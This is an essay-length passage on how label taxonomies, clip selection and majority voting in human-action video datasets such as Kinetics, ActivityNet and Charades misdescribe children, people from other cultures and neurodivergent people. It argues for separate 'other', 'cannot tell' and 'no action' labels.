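# Cultural and age bias in the labels of human-behaviour video datasets, and the case for an "unknown" category

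## How a video of people becomes labelled data

Human action recognition is the part of computer vision that names what people do in videos. Its programs learn from datasets of short clips, each labelled with a word or phrase such as "playing violin", "shaking hands" or "crying". Kinetics-700, one of the best-known datasets, has about 650,000 clips under 700 labels (Carreira, Noland and colleagues, 2019, *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset*). Other datasets label faces with emotions or hand gestures with names. *Video Understanding by Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists surveillance, autonomous driving, robotics, health care and education among the uses of this work.

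Bias can enter these datasets in two ways. Their builders may collect too few clips of some group, or their list of labels may fit some people's behaviour but misdescribe that of children, older people, people from other cultures, people who are acting or playing, and neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, ADHD or Tourette syndrome. One proposed remedy for the second problem is an "unknown" category, meaning any explicit answer outside the list of actions or feelings. Judging that proposal requires knowing how clips are labelled.

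In this invented example, a child of about five runs in circles on a lawn and flaps both hands at shoulder height. A parent films it on a phone and puts the video on YouTube. The steps that follow come from real datasets.

### From a list of words to a stored answer

Dataset builders usually choose the labels before they look for videos. They draw up a label taxonomy, a fixed list of categories that is often arranged in a hierarchy, and give every clip a label from it. For *VideoNet*, for example, Yadav, Salehi and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,000 actions in 37 fields such as skateboarding, coffee making and massage. They drew the actions from expert-written sources, used language models to extend the lists, and removed any action with too few videos online. Actions that people seldom film and post are therefore excluded before anyone looks at a clip.

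The next step is a search for videos of each action, and whether it finds the child on the lawn depends on the title the parent chose. The 400 actions in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) include "clapping", "jogging" and "celebrating", but not flapping hands or running in circles. The later 700-action list adds "being excited", so a video titled "So excited for the beach!" could turn up as a candidate for that category. Many autistic people use repetitive movement, commonly called stimming, to regulate sensation or emotion. If the parent had titled the video "stimming in the garden", no category on the 2017 list would lead to it.

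A person or a program then picks the moment that seems to match and cuts a clip around it, about ten seconds long in Kinetics and typically five in VideoNet. The clip leaves out whatever came before it, and the Kinetics annotators also had no sound. In the lawn example, an annotator might not see the sprinkler that started the running, or hear a shriek that would have shown whether the child was enjoying it.

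Annotators, who are people or now sometimes models, then assign labels to the clip. In many large datasets, they are given the name of one category and asked whether the clip shows it, rather than asked what is going on. In VideoNet, three annotators recruited online judged each candidate clip against an action's name and definition, and the majority decided. VideoNet's builders chose this format because their annotators were not experts, and checking one proposed action is easier than choosing among many. It worked for their subject. Specialists, or people trained for the purpose, checked 620 finished clips and confirmed the label of 605. But "being excited" has no shared definition of the kind skaters have for a skateboard trick, and further annotators from the same background might only repeat the first ones' reading.

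If two of the three annotators say yes to "being excited" and one says no, the clip enters the dataset labelled "being excited", just as it would if all three had said yes. That label becomes part of the ground truth, the set of answers used to train and test models. If two had said no, the clip would have been dropped, along with any record of what they thought the child was doing instead.

A pipeline can discard much of its material at this point. Carreira and colleagues report that at least three annotators confirmed 89% of candidate clips for "front raises", a weightlifting exercise, but 0.61% for "contemplating" and 0.36% for "comforting". The yield depends partly on how people title their videos and how briefly an action lasts, and it was even lower for "opening letter", so these figures don't prove that comforting is hard to see. Some teams discard ambiguous material on purpose. *AICA-Bench*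 (2026), a test of emotion recognition in still images, instructed annotators to reject any image too emotionally ambiguous to label reliably, and the team replaced the rejected images. One of its tasks requires a model to choose from joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. A high score on that task is no evidence of how well the model handles the kind of image the annotators rejected.

Models now do some of this work. For *iSafetyBench* (2025), a set of industrial safety videos, a person described each clip freely, then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed tags from a predefined taxonomy, so the tags were still limited to a fixed list. Yadav and colleagues automated more of the labelling for their training clips, but not their test clips. They crawled 8 million videos, used a model to find the moments where some action occurred, and took the label from the title or the spoken words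 nearby.

In the last step, training, a neural network processes the clips and adjusts its internal numbers until it gives the stored label a high score. It may do this using unexpected parts of the video. Wang and colleagues pretrained one network design on different datasets and mapped which parts of a cooking video most influenced each version. The version pretrained on a Kinetics dataset responded to the ginger and garlic around the knife, while a version pretrained on a dataset built around object movements responded to the knife's path. This is a single illustration rather than a measurement, but it suggests how a network might learn to recognise "celebrating" by the balloons.

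### What a label claims

A form label, such as "nodding head", names the visible movement, while a meaning label, such as "agreeing", names what somebody takes the movement to express or achieve.

For the child on the lawn, "flapping hands" is a form label, and anyone can check it against the frames. "Excited" is an inference from the child's arms and perhaps face. Many children flap when they are delighted, but some autistic people also flap when they are distressed, and a child may simply be pretending to be a bird. Ten silent seconds of each could look much alike. "Misbehaving" also depends on facts that the video can't show, such as whether somebody had a rule against running about there, whether the child knew it, and whether it was reasonable to expect a five-year-old to follow it. The same behaviour could be misbehaviour in a classroom but unremarkable at a picnic.

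An overdetermined label assigns an intention, feeling or character that the clip does not establish. "Misbehaving" is overdetermined for this clip, and so is "excited", unless the clip contains something more, such as the child shouting about the beach. Meaning labels can still be appropriate, because people who want a machine to watch videos mostly care about meaning. A carer would like to know whether the child is upset, and a count of arm movements is a poor substitute.

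Some label lists mix labels for movements with labels for what the movements mean. The 2017 Kinetics list has both "clapping" and "applauding", which involve the same hand movement, but only "applauding" implies approval of somebody. Other researchers keep the two kinds of label apart. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017), in their paper on *AffectNet*, a large collection of face images, note that the Facial Action Coding System, a standard inventory of facial movements, does not describe feelings directly; a second set of rules has to convert a combination of movements into "happiness". The dataset in *Mind the Gesture* (2025) contains 181 pairs of a gesture and a country where it offends, covering 76 countries. It records each gesture's physical description separately from its cultural meaning, so one movement can have several meanings without contradiction in the data.

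Form labels also need judgement, but less of it. The annotators of *SEWA DB* (2019), a video database of emotional behaviour, marked head nods and shakes only where the movement was unambiguous. An annotator labelling hand movements would likewise have to decide which ones count as flapping and which as waving.

### Why a classifier always names something

In a forced-choice task, the annotator must pick one of the listed categories. Annotators who may answer no to "being excited" are not quite making a forced choice, but the classifier trained on their answers usually is, for a simple arithmetic reason.

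For each clip the network computes a raw score for every category on the list. A function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities. With K categories and a raw score *o* for each, the probability of category *j* is

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(o_i)}$$

Because every category's share has the same total underneath it, the K probabilities sum to 1. Here is how that might go for the lawn clip and a list of three:

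| Category | Raw score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| celebrating | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| jogging | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| clapping | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.000 |

The output is "celebrating", at 67%. Suppose every score were five lower, at −3, −4 and −5, as though the clip resembled nothing on the list. The exponentials would shrink to about 0.050, 0.018 and 0.007, but the probabilities would stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. With three categories, the highest probability is always at least one third, whatever the video shows, and no probability is left for "none of these".

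*Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) uses the term "closed world assumption" for the premise that every input belongs to one of K classes. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) traces overconfidence to this assumption. Softmax measures how likely one known class is relative to the others, so an unfamiliar input can get a high score for the class it lies nearest to. A network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class can instead give low scores to all of them.

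Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that ignoring a model's low-probability answers helps somewhat but leaves many errors, because unfamiliar images often get high probabilities. They also point out that a model can learn an extra "other" class only from the kinds of "other" that somebody thought to collect.

Newer vision-language models, which take in video and reply in words, could in principle answer "unknown", but tests often don't allow that answer. The main test in VideoNet, for example, gives four possible actions for each clip, one of them correct, and has no "unknown" option.

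### "Other", "cannot tell" and "no action"

An annotator who wants to leave the list may have any of three reasons, and a single button marked "unknown" would mix them up.

"Other" means that the annotator can see what is happening but no category fits, as when the child is flapping and running in circles and the list has "clapping", "jogging" and "celebrating". "Cannot tell" means that the annotator cannot decide between categories because the clip doesn't show enough or the annotator doesn't know enough. It would be the right answer if the choice were between "excited" and "distressed" and the child had their back to the camera. "No action" means that nothing the taxonomy is meant to cover happens, as when the child stands by the fence.

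The distinction between "other", "cannot tell" and "no action" matters because each calls for a different response. Many "other" clips are a reason to revise the list of labels. "Cannot tell" is a reason to find a longer clip, restore the sound, or ask somebody who knows the child. "No action" clips need no correction, and they are useful in training because a camera in use will mostly record scenes like them.

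Some datasets already separate "no gesture" from "something else". For *The Jester Dataset*, Materzynska, Berger and colleagues had more than 1,300 people film themselves making 25 hand gestures meant for controlling a computer. They added two classes, "No gesture" for sitting or standing still and "Doing other things" for activities such as stretching, yawning or playing with one's hair. Each contributor recorded the second of these four times, with a different activity each time. In *Online Hand Gesture Recognition Using 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, Qin and Timotijevic (2026) use the dataset in a two-stage system where one network detects whether there is a gesture and a second classifies it. Jester doesn't need a "cannot tell" class because the people in the clips were following instructions, so the builders knew what each was supposed to be doing. Labellers of video from the street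 or a school don't have such instructions to rely on.

AffectNet comes closest to having all three. Its annotators could choose "None" for an expression outside the eight listed ones, such as sleepy, bored, confused or focused, "Uncertain" when they could not decide, and "Non-face" when the image held no usable face. They used "None" 35,322 times and "Uncertain" 13,163 times, together about 13% of the images with a usable face. *Re-learning of Child Model for Misclassified data by using KL Divergence* (2019) follows the original work in leaving out all three categories, on the ground that they are not facial emotions. A classifier trained on the remaining images cannot label a face "None" or "Uncertain".

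### Missing examples and missing words

A coverage gap occurs when the labels are suitable but too few examples of a group were collected under them. A taxonomy gap occurs when the list of labels is itself at fault, either because it has no suitable label for what a group does or because a boundary between labels is in the wrong place.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses two hypothetical engineers to show why it is worth distinguishing failures caused by too little data from those caused by biased labels. One engineer builds a smile detector that too often misses women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other has a program that rates job candidates and marks women down. He also collects more data on women, but the program does not improve, because his labels are human assessors'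 ratings, used in place of actual qualifications, and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

Gaps in what video datasets cover are easy to find. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) traced 56.6% of the clips with a known location to North America and 1.0% to Africa. *AViD Dataset* (Piergiovanni and Ryoo, 2020) shows frames of people greeting each other in four countries, and the greetings look quite different. The label "greeting" fits all four, so if a model has been trained on only one, adding clips of the others under the same label should help.

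More clips alone would not solve the problem of the child on the lawn. Suppose a team notices that its classifier does badly on autistic children and collects a thousand more clips of them, many showing hand-flapping, without changing the list of labels. If annotators checking for "celebrating" reject the clips, the extra effort adds nothing. If they accept them, the network learns from a thousand new examples that flapping is celebrating, and it will make the old mistake with more confidence.

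The two gaps can also occur together, and a coverage gap can hide a taxonomy gap, because nobody notices that a label is missing if the behaviour never appears in the clips. Piergiovanni and Ryoo searched in 22 languages and let annotators type a description when no suggested action fitted. They found 159 actions to add to an initial list of 736. The additions they mention are "medical procedures", "gardening" and "gokarting", none of them peculiar to one culture or age. Their result is good evidence that a list merged from three large datasets was still incomplete, but it doesn't yet show whose behaviour the list left out.

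## How annotation work produces a "ground truth"

Knowing who wrote a list of labels, and what happens to an annotator who disagrees with it, helps show whose behaviour the list leaves out. Several researchers have observed annotation work, and they generally conclude that people make ground truth as well as find it. The clip limits which labels are plausible, but people choose the categories and the material, and decide how to settle doubts.

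### Categories as decisions

Much of this fieldwork draws on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's book *Sorting Things Out* (1999). *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) summarises the book as saying that classifications represent social and technical choices whose ethical and political consequences are usually hard to see.

*Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025), an ethnography of computer vision research, describes a team that wanted to record everyday life on video and took its list of activities from a US government survey. The survey's rules classify cooking breakfast as a household activity, not childcare, though a parent making porridge for a toddler might consider it childcare. The rule may suit a survey, which has to assign each half-hour to a category, but it is still a decision about what counts as childcare, and the team adopted it along with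 the list.

Engdahl also cites the philosopher Ian Hacking on the difference between categories people define for themselves and categories experts impose on them. Hacking is best known for "looping effects", in which people who learn how others classify them may change their behaviour, and the category then has to change too. The people in a training clip rarely learn what label it received, so a looping effect would probably arise only through a system in use. Pupils who discover that a classroom camera system treats a lowered gaze as inattention might learn to stare at the board. The label "attentive" would then partly reflect which pupils know how the system works. The fieldwork described below did not test for this.

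### Who writes the list and who settles doubts

Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks in 2019 at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They held 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers, including some at other firms.

One job in Sofia was to label faces for a recognition program on mobile phones. The client's email told annotators to mark each face as male or female, put it in one of four age bands, and choose an ethnicity from "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". About 98% of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no entry for Middle Eastern people, unless the client meant "Caucasian" to cover them. The annotator managing the job nevertheless said that nobody had asked him a question about it. When the interviewer asked how he could tell that a woman was over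 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes.

When a reviewer in Buenos Aires did have doubts, she took them to a team leader, who could pass them to a quality analyst and finally to the client. The founder of the Sofia company said of clients, "we usually obey everything that they say". One reviewer remembered being sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong. She may have been, since the client knew what the product was for, but the procedure would have ended the same way if the client had been wrong.

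Several workers said that clear instructions and fewer classes made their work easier. When another client let the Buenos Aires team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the team worried about whether an SUV counted as a car and tried to guess what the client would value.

The study is limited as evidence about behaviour labels because the jobs it describes concerned cars and faces. The researchers also picked firms with clear hierarchies, where they expected power to be easier to trace. Many interviewees in Sofia had limited English, so "it's easy" may have been as much as some of them could comfortably say. The researchers did not compare the labels with any other record of what the images showed, so the study establishes who decides on the labels but not how often those decisions are wrong.

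*A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence closer to action recognition. Researchers in South Korea followed 75 people for three months as they labelled 559 hours of news and entertainment video, using a list of 1,763 categories of objects, actions and situations. The list's builders started from official classifications, including those of the national statistics office, and replaced or removed categories that did not suit the footage.

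Some of the 32 workers interviewed afterwards called the categories unrealistic. The list had separate categories for pine, oak, juniper and spruce, although the pictures were often too blurred to tell them apart. However, the only vessel on the list was a ferry. A worker from North Korea searched for "basket", found nothing, and blamed her poor knowledge of South Korean words, but the list had no such category. Gaps in a taxonomy are hard to discover if workers take them for their own mistakes.

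Most of these complaints were about objects, and only some carry over to behaviour. A missing basket is easy to spot once somebody looks for it, whereas an annotator can nearly always find a listed action that resembles an unlisted one. The beret is a closer parallel. You et al. report that it counted as military goods from a South Korean point of view but could be an ordinary hat from a North Korean one. Two people may likewise see the same nod and disagree about whether it means "agreeing".

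The researchers also compared labels across groups. Younger workers applied "criminals" 350 times, and workers aged 55 or over applied it 25 times. But the younger workers produced about twice as many labels overall, and the groups had labelled different clips. It is therefore unclear from these counts whether the difference comes from what people noticed or from what they were shown.

### What the builders leave out

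A team can also reduce disagreement by choosing its material. In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, Jaton (2017) followed three researchers who were writing a program to find the parts of a picture that attract attention. People differ on this, and for years the field had no ground truth for ordinary photographs. Liu and colleagues had created one in 2007. From 130,099 images, they kept 20,840 that, in their own judgement, contained a single eye-catching object. Three people then drew a rectangle around that object in each image, and the team kept only the images whose rectangles had 80% of their pixels in common. Disagreement between the three people removed more than a third of the images, leaving about 13,000. Other laboratories then competed on this material and accepted its narrower definition of the problem.

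The three researchers whom Jaton followed wanted more cluttered and realistic pictures, so they gathered 800 and paid 30 online workers to mark what stood out. Even so, they considered leaving out photographs of famous basketball players, because recognising a face draws the eye and they did not want their model to include that effect. This simplification was reasonable, but it would have excluded a real influence on people's attention.

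The everyday-life project that Engdahl studied is the only one of these cases built around video of people's daily actions. Engdahl followed it online for 14 months, interviewed 15 computer scientists and machine learning practitioners, and read its forum and guidelines. Almost a thousand people in several countries had worn cameras. The American list of activities did not match all of their lives, so the team negotiated with participants. When someone mentioned a missing activity, such as rock climbing, a senior team member asked that person to record it. Some gaps remained. People tend not to report morally sensitive activities in surveys, and Engdahl observes that the finished dataset shows daily life in the kitchen but not the toilet.

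The project's annotators wrote sentences such as "#C folds pizza box", where "#C" stands for the person wearing the camera. The guidelines excluded intentions and feelings. By asking for form labels, the team avoided most of the risk of overdetermined ones, but a model can't learn from these sentences why people did what they did.

Specialists also develop their categories in different ways. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), Muller and colleagues studied labelling teams that included subject experts. They distinguished principled, iterative and improvisational design. As the last two names suggest, a team need not settle everything before labelling starts.

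### How disagreement becomes one label

Suppose a silent ten-second clip shows a boy of about eight looking at the floor while a teacher talks to him, and the proposed label is "ignoring the teacher". Some annotators accept the label because they grew up where children are expected to look at an adult who is speaking to them. Others reject it because they grew up where children lower their eyes out of respect.

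Instructions can decide a label before anyone votes. If the guidelines define ignoring as "looking away from the speaker for most of the clip", an annotator who thinks the boy is being respectful still has to answer yes. You and colleagues recorded a real case in which a worker asked how to label a reporter dressed in a firefighter's uniform, and a manager replied that anyone without a microphone in hand should be labelled a firefighter. Annotators could all apply that rule in the same way and still mislabel a reporter who had put the microphone down.

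Payment affects how long annotators spend on doubtful cases. The Sofia company paid its annotators by the picture, and sometimes by the annotation, so they earned nothing extra for taking longer over a doubtful one. The South Korean workers had to find at least six labels for each clip, and one said she felt lucky when a person with earrings, a necklace and glasses appeared. Pay can also discourage dissent. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and reports that workers often avoid subjective answers because departing from the instructions can cost them their payment or bring penalties from the platform. The review does not measure how common such penalties are.

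Many projects also use attention checks, which are clips whose answers the dataset's builders chose in advance. These catch people who click at random, and they do little harm when the question is whether anyone is in the clip. But if a check shows a child with lowered eyes and the expected answer is "ignoring the teacher", an annotator who reads the child as respectful fails it just like one who wasn't watching.

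The last step is usually a majority vote. Say that 80% of the available annotators always read such clips as ignoring and 20% never do, and that the project draws annotators for each clip at random. With three annotators, "ignoring" wins whenever at least two come from the larger group:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

The same calculation for other numbers of annotators gives this:

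| Annotators per clip | Clips labelled "ignoring the teacher" | Clips where the smaller group's reading wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 2.0% |

Adding annotators makes the smaller group's reading rarer in the final labels. The usual argument for voting is that if each person is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, a larger vote is more likely to be correct. In this example, the answers depend on upbringing, which members of each group share, so extra votes give a better estimate of who is in the pool but not of what the boy is doing. If the project recruited 80% of its annotators from the other group, the percentages in the table would be reversed for the same clips.

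Quality control can then remove the evidence of disagreement. With three annotators per clip, members of the larger group match the majority on 96% of these clips and members of the smaller group on 36%. A project that dismisses annotators who often differ from the majority would lose the smaller group. Agreement between two randomly chosen annotators would then rise from 68% to 100% without anyone learning more about the boy.

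Real groups are never this uniform, and some disagreement is due to carelessness. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites work showing that annotators disagree for many reasons, and that recording the disagreement can improve models and reveal minority views and unclear tasks. One way to record it is with a soft label, which stores the whole spread of answers.

### What agreement shows

There is a good case for trusting labels that annotators agree on. Nearly everyone who watches a man fall off a ladder will say that he fell. When strangers with different backgrounds independently give the same answer, the simplest explanation is that they are seeing the same thing. Jaton stresses how much work goes into constructing a ground truth, but still grants that cars and faces are fairly unambiguous. In the project that Engdahl studied, outside scientists reported errors in the dataset and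 the team corrected them, which makes sense only if a label can be wrong about a video.

Science also needs shared categories. Two laboratories can't compare their fall detectors if they define "falling" differently, and a hospital can't count falls across its wards if each ward uses its own definition. Even Miceli and colleagues deny that standardisation is inherently harmful. A category also isn't arbitrary just because people chose it. People chose the length of the metre, but a table's length in metres is still a fact about the table.

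This case is convincing for labels like "sitting" and "falling", though annotators must still judge some things, such as when a movement begins. *Track Xplorer* (Cavallo and Demiralp, 2018) describes software for engineers who detect the movements of people with Parkinson's disease. It calls manual labels "generally affected by human interpretation, goal and bias", but doesn't measure how large the effect is.

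Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that different annotators, or the same annotator on another day, would give the same answer. Researchers often correct it for luck with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of clips on which two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each labels half of the clips "sitting", they would agree on about 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

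A label is valid if it describes what it is supposed to describe. Kappa measures agreement, not validity, so the microphone rule could produce a kappa of 1 even if it led annotators to label reporters as firefighters. Low agreement does count against validity, because if a clip has one right answer and the annotators split, some of them must be wrong.

To check validity, a team needs evidence other than another vote from the same pool of annotators. For a fall, that might be motion sensor data or the next ten seconds of video. For the boy, it might be his own account, or one from somebody who knows how he behaves when he is listening. These people can be mistaken or have their own motives. Munir and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts from Chicago in which students saw less aggression than community members did. The community members knew more about the setting, but they also flagged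 more posts because they wanted to protect their neighbours.

The value of agreement among annotators therefore depends on who they are and what they were told. Agreement that a clip shows "sitting" is strong evidence for the label if the annotators come from several countries and age groups and had no rule to guide them. But when annotators from one background label a clip "ignoring the teacher" after reading a definition based on gaze, they may agree only because of that definition and their shared background.

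## Where the lists of human actions come from

Annotators can agree only on labels that somebody has already written down. The builders of several well-known video datasets report taking their labels from a government survey of how Americans spend their days, the file names of motion-capture recordings, film scripts, and earlier datasets whose lists had similar origins.

### A survey with codes for everything else

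Most action datasets of the early 2010s covered sport, cooking or simple movements. Caba Heilbron, Escorcia and colleagues built *ActivityNet* (2015) to be closer to daily life. They cited figures from the American Time Use Survey showing that Americans spent an average of 1.7 hours a day on household activities and only 18 minutes on sport, exercise and recreation. They also drew their activities from the survey's list, which arranged more than 2,000 examples under 18 top-level categories. They picked 203 examples by hand, from seven of the categories, and gave no rule for the choice.

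The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025) is a later edition than the one the ActivityNet team used, but it still contains the ActivityNet labels "filing nails", "fumigating house" and "fixing mailbox". It also has a top-level category for religious and spiritual activities, with examples such as praying with others and visiting graves. None of ActivityNet's seven categories corresponds to it. The lexicon lists both Christmas lights and menorah candles among indoor decorations. ActivityNet's household branch has only the Christmas lights, though the older edition may not have included the candles.

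The survey covers people in the United States aged 15 and over (Zheng and Gao, 2024, *Fragmented Moments, Balanced Choices*). Younger children therefore appear in the lexicon mainly as people whom an adult looks after. The lexicon has codes for an adult tickling a child, scolding one or giving one a piggyback ride, but none for the child's part in these actions. Setting up a toy train track comes under the maintenance of "appliances, tools, and toys", which suits a parent preparing the toy better than a child playing with it. Education is an exception, with codes for classes, homework and detention. Older people are better represented because they answer the survey themselves.

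All this is reasonable in a survey of how adults and older teenagers use their time. It becomes a problem when somebody reuses the list to label videos that also show younger children.

However, the survey's designers allowed for activities they had not foreseen. Almost every branch of the lexicon ends in a code for activities "not elsewhere classified" (n.e.c.). Rodeo competitions have their own code, while cricket, table tennis and tai chi share "Playing sports n.e.c." with kite flying and playing in the snow. The choice of which sports get their own code is plainly American, but the survey still records someone who plays cricket as having played a sport.

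A separate group of codes, "Unable to Code", covers answers with too little detail, gaps in memory and refusals. The survey therefore has separate codes for "other" and "cannot tell". It also has a rough equivalent of "no action", since "doing nothing" is an example under relaxing and thinking. Refusal has no equivalent in video annotation, because nobody asks the people in the clips what they are doing.

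ActivityNet's household branch contains about 40 activities and no residual class. Such a class would have been hard to fill anywhere in the dataset, because the team found videos by searching for each activity's name and its synonyms, and people don't title their videos with the name of a residual category. The survey's staff need residual codes because they have to account for a respondent's whole day, including activities that fit no other code. Dataset builders can leave out a video that fits no class, and the finished dataset will still look complete.

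### How Kinetics got its labels

For Kinetics, Kay and colleagues combined labels from five earlier datasets, including ActivityNet, with the titles of motion-capture files and suggestions from online workers. When workers thought the proposed label was wrong for a clip, the team asked them for a better one, as AViD's builders later did. Some of the wording in Kinetics seems to come originally from the survey's lexicon. "Cleaning shoes", "shoveling snow" and "walking the dog" appear in that lexicon, in ActivityNet's household branch and in the Kinetics list, though such common phrases could also have come from elsewhere.

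HMDB51, another of the five sources, had a more casual origin. According to Gutha's (2025) master's thesis, *The Datasets Behind Human Action Recognition in Computer Vision Research*, its builders asked students to collect clips of human actions from films and the internet. They set rules for the clips, such as a minimum length of one second, but largely left the choice of actions to the students. The resulting list includes "talking" and "drinking", but also "draw sword" and "shoot bow".

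Labels can also disappear when lists are merged. A third source, UCF101, has the label "playing dhol" (the dhol is a South Asian drum). Kinetics has 22 labels of the form "playing violin", from the accordion to the xylophone, but none for the dhol. Kay and colleagues don't explain the omission. They may have found too few videos or decided that "playing drums" was enough.

The finished list of 400 actions includes capoeira, tai chi, cricket, hopscotch and "crawling baby", so it is not narrowly Western or adult. But it has no label for bowing, though it has "shaking hands", "hugging" and "kissing", and none for walking with a stick or a frame, though it has "using segway". It also has no "other" class. The team grouped nine labels as "miscellaneous", but these are all named actions, such as "laying bricks" and "tapping pen".

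### How unusual versions of an action drop out

A classifier learns what a label means from the clips filed under it, so the choice of clips matters as much as the choice of words. For example, many Deaf audiences applaud by holding up both hands and twisting them. If someone posted a video of this on YouTube with "applauding" in the title, the search for Kinetics clips could find it, because "applauding" is on the Kinetics list. The clip would still have to pass several more stages to enter the dataset.

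Kay and colleagues chose which moments of a video to use with image classifiers trained on pictures that people had selected in Google Image Search. They cut a clip around each of the two frames that best matched an action. If most pictures for "applauding" show palms meeting, then in a video of a Deaf audience where most people wave their hands and a few clap, the classifiers may choose frames that show the few. Kay and colleagues were not very concerned about this stage, because they argued that the whole video is about the action and that a clip contains hundreds of frames besides the chosen one. That is plausible for a video of one person juggling, but less so for a crowd in which people do different things.

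Next, workers watched the silent clip and answered a question of the form "Can you see a human performing the action applauding?" They could answer yes, no or unsure, or report that the video didn't play or showed no real person. A clip needed three yes votes from at most five workers. An "unsure" vote had the same effect as a "no", so a clip with two yes votes and three "unsure" votes was rejected. The finished dataset has no category for clips that workers found unclear.

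If each worker independently says yes with probability *p*, the chance that a clip passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

This makes the vote much harsher on unfamiliar versions of an action than the workers themselves are:

| Chance that a worker says yes | Chance that the clip passes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 31.7% |
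| 20% | 5.8% |

Suppose 20% of the candidate clips for "applauding" show the Deaf form, and workers recognise ordinary clapping 90% of the time but the Deaf form 40% of the time. After the vote, the Deaf form makes up about 7% of the accepted clips. These numbers are invented, but the vote would similarly reduce the share of any version of an action that fewer than half of the workers recognise. It also removes many clips that don't show the action, which is its purpose.

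The team also dropped whole labels. After workers had judged 20 clips for a label, the team calculated how many contained the action, and typically began by requiring half. It dropped labels below the threshold to avoid paying workers to reject bad clips. An action that people do often but seldom name in a video title would tend to fail this test. The team seems to have relaxed its standards for some labels later, since Kinetics-700 kept "contemplating" despite its very low yield.

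In the last stage, the team used a model trained on the clips collected so far to sort each label's clips by its confidence, which they describe as "a measure of how prototypical they were". Mislabelled clips tended to rank low, so people concentrated on checking the lowest-ranked clips by hand. The model didn't delete any clips, and a checker who knew about Deaf applause could have kept a clip of it. But a correctly labelled clip of an unusual version of an action was more likely to be checked than a mislabelled clip that looked typical.

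Kay and colleagues looked briefly for bias in the finished dataset. They found little gender bias, but two labels showed possible age bias. The classifier often failed on crying people who were not babies. It also seemed to do better on adults wrestling in a ring than on children wrestling at home, though they couldn't tell whether age or setting made the difference. One would expect both results if a model learns the most common version of an action and does worse on the others, but neither shows which stage of data collection was responsible.

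### Charades and the most frequent phrases

YouTube has few videos of people doing dull things, because hardly anyone would watch them. To collect such videos, Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (*Hollywood in Homes*, 2016) paid online workers to write short scenes of home life and film themselves acting them out. Their dataset, Charades, has 9,848 videos and 157 action labels.

The action labels in the Charades dataset came from film scripts and crowd workers. The research team counted the nouns and verbs in 549 film scripts for scenes set in 15 kinds of room, and selected 40 objects and 30 actions. Each worker saw one room, five of the objects and five of the actions, and had to use two of each in a paragraph about something realistic and commonplace. The team then extracted combinations of verb, preposition and noun from the paragraphs and grouped the most frequent into labels such as "pouring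 into cup" and "folding towel".

This method has advantages over searching YouTube. An action didn't have to be entertaining to be included, and the writers could draw on their own homes. Most of the resulting labels also seem to be form labels.

But by selecting frequent phrases, the team excluded actions that few of its writers mentioned. The workers lived in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and, for a time, India, and the first three countries supplied an estimated 73% of the videos. If only a tenth of the writers had described removing their shoes at the door, the phrase might have been too rare to be selected, however common the habit is elsewhere. The prompts also limited what writers could describe. Someone whose grandmother prays in the living room every morning could include that in a scene only alongside two objects and two actions from a list based on popular films.

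Kinetics and Charades therefore miss different activities. Kinetics is more likely to include activities that people film but seldom do at home, such as bungee jumping, while Charades is more likely to include household activities that people seldom film, such as folding towels. An activity that a small group does at home and rarely films could be missing from both lists, in which case merging them would not add it.

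### What dataset papers leave unexplained

These three datasets are relatively well documented. To see what researchers usually write about their data, Gutha read 1,320 papers from three leading computer vision conferences and catalogued the 967 datasets of people that the papers used or mentioned. Much of the field relies on a few of them. UCF101 appeared in 324 of the papers, HMDB51 in 241 and the 400-label version of Kinetics in 215. An arbitrary choice in one dataset's list of actions can affect hundreds of later experiments.

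Only two of the 1,320 papers tried to define "action". Both started from the philosopher Donald Davidson's view, which one summarises as "intentional biological movement". One of the two concluded that falls belong in an action dataset only if the person fell on purpose. Gutha objects that this would exclude falls, seizures and tics, some of which a hospital would want a system to detect.

The definition also causes problems for labelling. If every action is intentional, an action label implies intent even when the clip can't show whether, for instance, someone is jerking their head on purpose or has a tic.

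Gutha proposes "observable human movement that conveys meaningful behavior in a given context" instead. This definition doesn't require intention, but somebody still has to decide what counts as meaningful. An autistic person who rocks to calm down is doing something useful, yet the movement may convey nothing to a stranger watching the video. A seizure is not an attempt to convey anything either. For annotation, it might be simpler to drop "meaningful" and ask whether the system's users need to know about the movement.

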